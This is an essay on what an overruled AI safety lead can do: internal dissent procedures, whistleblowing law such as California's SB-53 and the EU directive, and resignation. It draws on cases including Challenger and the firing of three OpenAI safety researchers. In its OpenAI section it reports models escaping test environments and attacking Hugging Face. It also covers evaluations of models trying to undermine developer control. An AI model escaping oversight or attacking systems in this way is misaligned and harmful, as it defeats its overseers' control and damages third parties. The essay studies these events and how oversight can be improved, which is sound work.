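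Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the NRC's process may be the most instructive model for an AI project. Some government dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear an objection, whereas the NRC's tries to resolve it, which suits technical disputes. But an AI company would have to move much faster. The NRC aims to reach a first decision in 135 business days, or 27 weeks, while the lead in the invented case is asking for a six-week delay. The NRC's rules allow managers to act sooner when an objection seems to involve an immediate danger.

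### What the NRC knows about its own procedure

It is hard to say how often these objections change anything. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two dissent processes from surveys, interviews and written comments. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the rest. The managers and staff Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to be heard and answered. That is a decent reason to have them, but it is much less reassuring to an engineer who thinks a reactor is unsafe.

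Fear of the consequences of dissent is a persistent problem. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) quotes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's acknowledgement that the perception of such consequences can discourage staff from raising concerns, whether or not anyone had suffered them. In January 2018, the agency circulated a 100-page study of reprisals and their "chilling effect". The study's author, Renee Pedersen, had managed both of the agency's dissent programmes for many years, according to *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018), a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

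The NRC revised its rules in 2023, partly in response to that study. The dissent procedures came up again in June 2025, when former commissioners, managers and staff attended a workshop on the agency's culture. One of the workshop's four sessions was partly about improving those procedures, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). A well-written procedure may not protect a safety lead at an AI company either.

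### Eteplirsen: an appeal that reached the top

In 2016, the FDA had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease make almost none of a protein called dystrophin, and their muscles waste away until they die, often in their twenties. Eteplirsen helps some of them make a shortened form of the protein. Its maker, Sarepta, had tested it mainly in a study of 12 boys.

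The FDA can give a drug accelerated approval if it changes something measurable in the body that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In a later group of 12 patients, the average dystrophin level rose from 0.16% of normal to 0.44% after 48 weeks. The two sides mostly agreed that the drug had raised dystrophin a little, but disagreed about whether such a small increase was reasonably likely to help anyone. In April, before those results were available, a panel of outside advisers had voted 7 to 6 against the case for accelerated approval.

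Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug. She thought the increase was enough, given how serious the disease was and the flexibility the law allowed. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, thought it was far too small. He feared that families would be given false hope and go through weekly infusions for what he called a "scientifically elegant placebo", and that other companies would expect approval on equally thin evidence.

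Unger appealed in July through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes. A review board led by Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, examined the case. Borio shared Unger's doubts about the evidence and criticised how early and how closely Woodcock had involved herself in the review. The commissioner, Robert Califf, had the final decision. He deferred to Woodcock's judgement in September, and the FDA approved eteplirsen three days later.

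Unger lost, but his appeal was useful. The head of the agency had to read the strongest case against the approval and explain in writing why he was letting it stand. The FDA published the exchange, so doctors and insurers could see how weak some of its scientists thought the evidence was. The drug's label stated that the company had not established a clinical benefit. The FDA also required another trial to test for a benefit, and Sarepta missed the original 2021 deadline for reporting the results.

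Afterwards Unger stayed at the FDA and led a drug review office for several more years. He had taken the dispute as far as the rules allowed, and he could accept the decision without pretending to agree with it. A safety lead at a company with no formal dispute procedure would find it harder to know when they had done enough.

One criticism of Califf's deference is that an appeal adds little to a scientific argument if the person at the top checks only that the right official made the decision. His defenders can reply that a commissioner who personally re-decided every disputed drug would be replacing the specialists' judgment with that of one doctor who has little time for each case. An AI company's board would face the same problem, since it can't repeat the safety tests. It can still ask whether the chief executive understood the result, and whether the reasons for accepting it would have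 sounded convincing without a launch date.

### Challenger: a refusal that someone else signed around

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets in sections and sealed the joints between them with rubber rings. Cold rubber is stiffer and takes longer to seal a gap. On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger was due to launch, Thiokol's engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past a ring on that flight.

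Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that a failed joint could kill a crew. That evening he and his colleagues told NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53°F. NASA's booster managers objected strongly, pointing out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a warm day, so the link with temperature wasn't clear.

The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had stronger evidence than they presented. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings and left out the undamaged ones. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, the four with the coldest joints all had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest only about once in 250 times, though choosing the cut-off after seeing the data makes this look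 somewhat stronger than it is. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the failure to look at all the flights together. An objector who is about to lose for lack of proof should check whether the company's existing data already provides it.

Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and the four managers present agreed to recommend the launch without giving the engineers a vote.

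NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster project and was at the launch site in Florida, refused to sign it. A manager in Utah signed and faxed it instead. McDonald kept arguing with NASA's booster managers, adding that there was ice on the launch pad and that the ships sent to recover the boosters were in rough seas. They told him these weren't his concerns but said they would pass them on.

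Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The commission later found that the NASA officials who gave the final approval had never heard about the argument over the rings.

By refusing to sign, McDonald avoided vouching for a launch he thought was unsafe, but he couldn't stop it, because NASA accepted another signature. His concern also stopped one level below the people who made the final decision, though he couldn't have known that for certain. If someone promises to pass on a safety lead's objection, the lead should ask for a copy of the message or send the objection directly to the person who decides.

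Both engineers told the commission what had happened. McDonald spoke up from the back of a closed hearing after a NASA manager gave an incomplete account. Thiokol took responsibilities away from both of them. It put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint only after pressure from the commission's chairman and members of Congress, and he stayed with the company until 2001. Boisjoly found working there unbearable, left within the year, and spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

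### The warnings at OpenAI

A recent case at an AI company resembles Challenger in that the schedule was part of the response to a safety concern. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. They did so months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

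DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which reprints the full account, adds that the employees said OpenAI introduced no extra security measures in response. Two employees also said staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed them or acted too slowly. A spokesperson said OpenAI took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and needed to move faster on security.

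The newspaper saw the emails, so the exchange is fairly well supported. Whether the employees' advice would have prevented the attack is less certain. That depends on what monitoring they wanted, on which tests, and how quickly anyone would have responded to an alarm. OpenAI's chief scientist had attributed the lack of monitoring to the company underestimating the model. If the emails covered the same tests, at least two people had given the company a reason to be more careful.

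The executives defended the disputed testing conditions by pointing to the release date. This is the deadline case described earlier, in which nobody says the objection is wrong. The employees could have asked for a written answer to a narrower question, such as which tests would run without monitoring and who had accepted that risk. They might still have lost, but an executive would have had to take responsibility for the decision by name.

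The day before the newspaper published its report, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. OpenAI had by then suffered a series of public incidents, so the decision is weak evidence of how it would treat a warning without such incidents. But it shows that staff objections can stop a release even at the company that ignored the earlier emails.

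### Open objection and covert obstruction

A lead who keeps being overruled may be tempted to slow the release down without saying so. In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), the political scientist Rosemary O'Leary studied public servants who worked against their superiors' wishes, usually without making their disagreement public. She calls this "guerrilla government". Their methods include leaking, quietly helping outside groups, and obeying orders in public while ignoring them in private. In one of her cases, officials in Nevada worked with environmental groups, without their superiors' knowledge, to get water for wetlands that were drying out.

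In O'Leary's account, some of these officials protected things the public valued, and others pursued private obsessions. The two can feel much the same from the inside, because both kinds of official believe they know better than the people in charge.

Open objection by a safety lead differs from covert obstruction in that the people in charge know what the lead is doing and can respond to it. Saying "I won't sign this, and you will need to find somebody else" is open objection. Covert obstruction includes booking the test computers for a week to delay the launch, reporting 12 failures when there were 8, and taking three days over a repair that needs one. The chief executive can argue with a lead who refuses openly, or replace them, but can't respond in either way to a delay that looks like an ordinary technical problem.

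The best defence of covert obstruction is that open objection sometimes fails when lives are at stake. If McDonald could have delayed the Challenger launch by inventing a sensor fault, seven people might have lived, and it is hard to say he would have been wrong to do it.

But a rule for safety leads also has to cover cases in which they are mistaken, and nobody can correct a mistaken lead who obstructs in secret. A safety lead's influence also depends on other people believing the test results. If the chief executive discovers one faked delay, every later warning will look like another trick, including those from colleagues who never lied. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the same worry about the power to halt training, since someone could use a safety concern as cover for sabotage. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would reduce that risk.

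People who expect a fair hearing have less reason to resist covertly, so managers can make such resistance less likely. O'Leary advises managers to listen to dissenters and give them several ways to object, but also to set limits and know when to stop.

### When to reopen a decision

The main argument against objecting further is that an organisation can't function if every decision stays open, which is the reasoning behind "disagree and commit". A product team can't plan around a release that the safety lead might challenge again next week, and other staff would want the same right to appeal.

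The NRC responds by limiting the grounds for a second hearing. Its programme normally won't take an issue the same person has already raised unless there is significant new information. The case closes after an appeal, which must stay within the original dispute and concentrate on technical flaws in the decision.

A company could apply a similar rule to releases. It would reopen the decision if any of these things happened:

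- New evidence changes the estimate of the risk, such as a confirmed attack or a worse test result.
- The people who decided turn out not to have seen an important finding.
- The company hasn't kept a condition of the release.
- The company wants to give the model new abilities or offer it to more people.

In the invented case, the chief executive released the model because added monitoring was supposed to make up for the weak safeguards. If the lead runs the eight successful methods against the live monitoring and it catches only three, that result would justify reopening the decision, because the reason for releasing the model would have turned out to be false. Repeating the original figure of 8 in 100 in stronger language would not justify reopening it.

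A rule requiring new evidence can be unfair if the company controls whether anyone looks for it. A chief executive could refuse to pay for another test and then say that nothing has changed. The lead should ask for follow-up tests and access to the monitoring logs when the company makes the decision, while the lead can still bargain for them. Someone other than the chief executive should also judge whether the evidence is new enough. At the NRC, the programme manager and the head of enforcement, rather than the manager who made the disputed decision, screen the objections.

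Deadlines would help as well. The chief executive might have two days to answer an objection before a release, and the board a week to hear an appeal. If the danger could be severe and irreversible, the release should wait for the board, since a week's delay usually does much less harm than a mistake nobody can undo. For a smaller risk, the company could launch while the appeal continues, provided it could still withdraw the model.

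## The case for taking the objection outside the company

An appeal to the board still leaves the company judging its own release. Defenders of external disclosure think this is inadequate when outsiders bear most of the danger. In the invented case, the managers of a hospital that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack had no part in the decision. Nobody told them that testers had beaten the safeguards in 8 of 100 attempts, so they couldn't prepare for the attack or ask a regulator to look into the release.

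The company is also a poor judge of its own conduct. Its executives and directors could lose money if they delayed the release, and the chief executive would have to admit a mistake to reverse it. Even if they are honest, they may find a reassuring interpretation of a test more convincing than an outsider would. A regulator's staff can misread a test too, but they have no stake in releasing on schedule.

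Disclosure to a regulator is easier to undo than disclosure to a newspaper. A regulator who finds nothing wrong can close the file, but nobody can withdraw a story once people have read it.

### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George developed the best-known test for whistleblowing in the early 1980s. One of his main examples was the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Engineers knew about the problem, and managers decided not to fix it. De George argued that the engineers had done their duty by telling the managers and did not have to go public. He held that going public is permissible if three conditions hold, and a duty only if two more hold.

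Disclosure is permissible only if it concerns serious and considerable harm to the public. The invented case probably qualifies, since working help with a major cyberattack could cause such harm and the company thought the danger real enough to set a limit. The employee must also have reported the concern to their immediate superior, which the lead has done.

If the superior does nothing effective, the employee must exhaust the company's internal procedures, up to the board. The lead hasn't done this, because only the chief executive has rejected the objection so far. On a strict reading, the lead would have to wait for the board even if the release is tomorrow. It seems more sensible to ask whether the board could answer before the harm became irreversible, and to consider the procedures exhausted if it hasn't answered by then.

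Disclosure becomes a duty only if the employee also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer of a serious and likely danger. The lead has the test report, the limit of 2 and the decision to release. Those documents would convince almost anyone that the company exceeded its own limit. They are less convincing evidence of danger to the public, because an impartial observer might accept that the added monitoring makes up for the weak safeguards.

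The last condition requires good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, with a chance of success that justifies the personal risk. Authorities do sometimes act, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But he sued after an attack, and a safety lead with one worrying test and no victims has less to offer an investigator.

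On De George's view, the lead may disclose once the board has refused or failed to answer in time, but probably doesn't have to.

### Davis and the lead's own part in the wrong

Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes about engineering ethics, thought De George was wrong to base the duty to disclose on preventing harm. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he pointed out that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they report. The crew was already dead when Roger Boisjoly told the Challenger commission what had happened at Thiokol, so it is hard to explain why he had to testify if the purpose was to prevent harm.

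Davis answered that Boisjoly had worked on the boosters, and keeping quiet would have made his own work part of a wrong. His theory applies to people who voluntarily joined a legitimate organisation. It requires them to disclose what they learned through their work there if they believe, correctly and with good grounds, that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their work will contribute to it unless they speak.

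The two theories give different answers in the invented case. Suppose the company publishes a system card that calls the safeguards "robust" and leaves out the failed test. Davis would probably require the lead to speak out, because the lead's testing now helps mislead the public, even if no attack follows and no regulator responds. De George would first ask how much harm the card was likely to do and whether speaking out would change anything.

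Suppose instead that the card is honest and the chief executive has made a defensible judgement that the benefits outweigh the risk. The lead may think the judgement is wrong, but a mistaken judgement isn't always serious moral wrongdoing. Under Davis's theory, the lead then has no duty to disclose, though De George's conditions may still permit disclosure.

A weakness of Davis's account is that it places no duty on an employee who had no part in the release. An accountant who finds the failed test in a shared folder has contributed nothing to the wrong, but could warn people as well as the lead could. De George's theory handles the accountant's case better than Davis's account does, though it handles Boisjoly's less well. A safety lead's work nearly always contributes something to the release, so Davis's question is hard for a lead to avoid.

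### California's SB-53

The law matters because a safety lead may be morally free to disclose and still lose their job for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, named whistleblower protections among the key ways to learn about risks that companies don't publish. A few months later, California passed SB-53, which took effect in January 2026.

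The law protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety lead but not an accountant or an outside contractor. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government.

To report a concern under SB-53, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB-53. The employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include newspapers or outside evaluators.

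Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for other reasons.

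The lead in the invented case may still fall outside this protection. SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight". The lead fears that a person will use the model's help to attack someone. If that person directs the attack step by step, it might not count, even if it is devastating.

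The other ground depends on what the company has published. SB-53 requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so a release that broke a binding limit of 2 would break the law, and the lead could report it. If the framework lets leadership decide what is safe enough, as OpenAI's does, the same release may be lawful. SB-53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework. The lead could therefore be protected in reporting a dishonest system card even when reporting the release itself would not be protected.

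Even a protected report might not achieve what the lead wants. SB-53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond, and it punishes violations with fines rather than by stopping a release.

### Europe and the proposed federal law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects more people than SB-53 does, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. They can go to the authorities without first complaining inside the company. The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of the largest models, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

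European law also protects some disclosures to the press. A worker can go public if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. A worker can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

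All this concerns breaches of the law, but the Directive defines a breach broadly enough to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A lead could argue that releasing a model whose safeguards are known to be weak defeats that purpose, although the company would answer that it had assessed the risk and added monitoring. Each member state applies the Directive through its own employment law, so a lead sacked from a job in San Francisco may get little help from it.

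US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The second kind of report comes closest to the invented case, because it doesn't require the company to have broken a law. But the chief executive responded by adding monitoring, so the lead would have to persuade a court that this response was not appropriate.

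All three laws may therefore fail to cover an overruled objection to a lawful release. They mainly help staff who can point to a broken rule or a concealed danger. Someone who thinks the company followed its rules but accepted too much risk is protected only if the danger is large and specific enough to qualify.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in June 2024. In an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that ordinary whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which have since had mixed success:

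- **No agreements that forbid criticism over risks.** OpenAI gave up such terms for departing staff in 2024. SB-53 bans contracts that stop covered employees making protected reports, but doesn't protect criticism in public.
- **An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.** California now requires an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors, and the European AI Office takes anonymous reports. Neither arrangement provides the independent body.
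- **A culture of open criticism.** The signatories wanted staff to be able to raise risks with outsiders as well as managers, while protecting trade secrets. OpenAI says it encourages criticism, and the researchers it fired in 2026 say their former colleagues are now afraid.
- **No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.** European law offers something similar for breaches of the AI Act. No American law gives AI staff this protection in general.

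### The firing of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders. None of them had gone to a regulator with an overruled objection to a release, but their case is relevant because it concerns what safety staff may tell the outside experts who are supposed to check a company's work.

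Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, while METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR had brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs. Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Today's models write out much of their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI's staff had used it to investigate the attack. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She had also signed a letter calling for slower AI development.

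On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI soon began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that security staff called in three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

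OpenAI explained the firings in a 9 October note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in public. The company denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said it had never fired anyone for that. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

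The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. They denied leaking to The Information and said its article had damaged their work. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt also denied being the source.

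Korbak objected partly to how OpenAI fired him. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said managers told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' thinking.

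The reason for Wang's dismissal is the least clear. She said OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. By Wang's account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

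The two sides still disagree about whether the researchers disclosed anything confidential, whether the rules were clear, and why OpenAI acted. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason publicly. To judge these claims, outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies in force that summer, and some of the messages may no longer exist. Korbak plausibly calls disappearing messages ordinary security practice, but they make it harder for him to prove what he sent.

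Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues say the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while they worked, so a researcher might honestly have thought a conversation was allowed when a security officer thought it plainly wasn't. Their letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, which is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI simply punishes criticism. But a company could tolerate a petition and still punish close contact with outside investigators, because such contact gives criticism more force.

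METR and Redwood were also not on SB-53's list, so the law probably gave the three little protection for talking to them. A lead in Korbak's position should get written permission that names the outside contacts, the subjects and the channels before saying anything substantive.

### What outside evaluators can now do

A company can make disclosure less dangerous by giving outsiders access. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

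Outside evaluators have much narrower access than employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

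Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms for outside review. Transluce staff will have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception, with access that Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and can redact confidential material, and Transluce can't publish results about models that are only in internal use. But it can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it can take concerns directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full findings.

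The rules on talking to employees matter most to an overruled lead. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but a lead can't use this route to report a problem without managers knowing. According to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

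The assessments also cover the wrong subjects for the invented case. The assessors are mostly studying whether models misbehave in training or internal use, but the lead is concerned that customers can misuse a released model. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI had approved the lead as a contact, the lead could lawfully answer an assessor's questions, but might never be asked about the failed test. The longer assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend to run in early 2027 would be more useful, because it would include how test results affect release decisions.

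Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over the assessment's staff and scope. That control is a serious weakness, but some limits are reasonable for people handling unreleased models, and the assessors can at least report them. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

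Anthropic's arrangement looks more promising for an overruled lead. Hindustan Times reports that the company agreed to give METR staff employee-like access, including office space and internal tools, and told employees to share information with METR, except for categories such as the design of its models. A lead there apparently has the company's permission to tell METR about a failed safeguards test. This is a lawful way to get an outside opinion, though METR can't stop a release. Anthropic could also narrow the permission later, and SB-53 doesn't protect reports to METR as it does reports to the Attorney General.

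### Breach of confidence

A company trusts its safety lead with sensitive information, and the lead has usually promised in writing to keep it confidential. A lead who discloses it breaks that promise, and may be acting on a judgement that better-informed people have considered and rejected.

Defenders of disclosure reply that a promise to an employer can't oblige someone to hide a serious danger from its likely victims. American trade secrets law partly supports this view, since it protects people who give secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But the argument is weaker when the company has acted lawfully and the dispute is over how much risk to accept.

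Disclosure also takes only one person. Suppose 20 employees know about a test, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear about it. If they decide independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will go public, even if nearly all of them judge correctly. This is a good reason for a lead to ask trusted colleagues with access to the same evidence why they haven't spoken, and to prefer telling a regulator over going public, because a regulator can check one person's claim before acting on it.

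### Details that would help an attacker

If the lead published the eight methods that beat the safeguards, the disclosure could increase the danger, because attackers could use them immediately. The lead can publish the failure rate without the methods, as an honest company would in its system card.

Attackers can learn something even from the failure rate. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried 12 times would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, so knowing the figure would encourage attackers to keep trying. Real attackers are probably less skilled than the testers, and many would keep trying without knowing the figure. Still, a lead should give a regulator the full result first and let the company repair the safeguards before any figure becomes public, unless the company is using the delay to avoid the repair.

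### Candour inside the company

Safety work depends on people writing down bad news. If engineers expect a colleague to pass their notes to a newspaper, they may stop recording their doubts, and managers may limit who sees test results. The lead would then know less about the next model. OpenAI's research leaders similarly said after the firings that the company can't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

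Punishing disclosure can also make staff less candid. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter, but people who have just seen three colleagues fired for unclear reasons have an obvious motive to say less.

Clear rules would help with both problems. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A company could let any safety employee take a test result to a named evaluator without asking a manager, provided the evaluator keeps attack methods and trade secrets confidential. Engineers would know who might read their notes, and an overruled lead could get an independent opinion without risking their job.

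## The case for resigning

A safety lead who has lost every appeal and still thinks the release is wrong can leave the company. Defenders of resigning usually give several reasons at once, but these justify different kinds of resignation, and a lead can act on some of them without leaving.

### Four reasons to leave

The simplest reason for a safety lead to resign is to stop contributing to a release they think is wrong. But moving to an unrelated team would achieve much the same thing, so this reason requires resignation only if the company refuses the move, or if the lead objects to so much of the company's work that no job there would be acceptable.

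People also resign to keep their integrity, an idea closely associated with the philosopher Bernard Williams. They want their work to fit what they believe. A lead who spends months telling customers that the safeguards are adequate, without believing it, may not make an attack any more likely, but is still saying things they think are false as part of the job.

Resigning can also be stronger evidence of a safety lead's concern than calling a release dangerous, because people who don't mean it are less likely to give up a good job. Suppose that 20 in 100 leads who thought a release dangerous would resign over it, and that 2 in 100 who thought it acceptable would leave in the same month for other reasons. An outsider who started at even odds should then be about 91% sure that a lead who left thought the release dangerous. If competitors offered so much money that 15 in 100 of the leads who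 thought it acceptable would leave, the figure would fall to 57%. Even a resignation that involves a great sacrifice shows only that the lead is sincere, and a sincere lead may have misread a test result.

A resignation is weaker evidence when the person gives up little by leaving. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Alexandra Hall Hall interviewed two former officials of the first Trump administration, Kurt Volker and Miles Taylor. They disagreed about how officials should resist a president, but both scorned colleagues who resigned after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The administration had two weeks left, so those colleagues were about to lose their jobs anyway.

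The remaining reason to resign is freedom to speak. Eric Rubin, a former US ambassador, told Hall Hall that diplomats who want to oppose their government's policy in public must resign first. A safety lead who has left can give interviews, advise legislators or help outside evaluators design better tests without the company's approval.

### Quiet, public, threatened and collective resignations

Someone who only wants to stop contributing, or to keep their integrity, can usually leave quietly. Jill Rutter resigned in 1997 as press secretary to Gordon Brown, then the UK's finance minister, because she couldn't bear working for him. She later turned down an invitation to testify to a parliamentary committee, partly because she thought she might want to return to government. But silence can mislead people if the lead's name is on a system card that calls the safeguards "robust". Readers will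 go on assuming that the lead agrees, and the lead may have to correct that publicly to keep their integrity.

| Reason | Quiet | Public | Threatened | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stop contributing | Enough | Enough | Only if the threat works, or the lead then leaves | Adds little, unless the release can't happen without the group |
| To keep one's integrity | Usually enough | Needed if silence would mislead people | Only if the lead means it | Not needed |
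| To send a signal | Reaches managers at most | Yes | Yes, if managers believe it | Yes, and harder to dismiss |
| To speak freely | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Unlike other kinds of resignation, a threat to resign can achieve its aim without the safety lead leaving. For the threat to work, the lead has to make it before the launch, and the chief executive has to believe it and find the lead hard to replace. Matt Waxman, who worked on the treatment of detainees at the US Defense Department, told Hall Hall, "You only get to resign once." A lead who threatens to leave over every lost argument will soon have to leave or be ignored.

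Threats also pressure the chief executive regardless of whether the lead is right. It is easier to defend a warning about something the lead won't personally do, such as "I'll leave if I have to tell customers that the safeguards passed." The chief executive can still release the model and keep the lead by telling customers the truth.

A collective resignation is harder to blame on one person's grievance, and it can leave the company without the staff it needs for the release. It is also hard to organise. Taylor, who was chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, spent six months trying to arrange one because he thought nobody would notice if he left alone. By his account, he had serious conversations with several of the administration's most senior figures, but all of them backed out. To avoid leaving alone, safety staff could each promise to resign only if four others do.

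### The Foreign Office lawyers and the invasion of Iraq

The closest parallel from government is the dispute over the legality of invading Iraq in March 2003. Michael Wood, the chief legal adviser at the UK Foreign Office, and Elizabeth Wilmshurst, one of his deputies, both advised before the invasion that it would be unlawful without a further decision by the UN Security Council. After the government rejected their advice, Wilmshurst resigned and Wood stayed in his post.

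The UN Security Council authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Its 1991 ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. British government lawyers accepted that a serious enough breach of those terms could revive the 1990 authorisation, but they disagreed with ministers about who had to determine that a breach had occurred. In November 2002 the Council passed Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a final chance to comply and provided for the Council to meet if it failed. Wood and Wilmshurst thought the Council would then have to decide whether the failure justified force. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, thought it only had to discuss the matter, because France and others had tried and failed to make the resolution require a decision.

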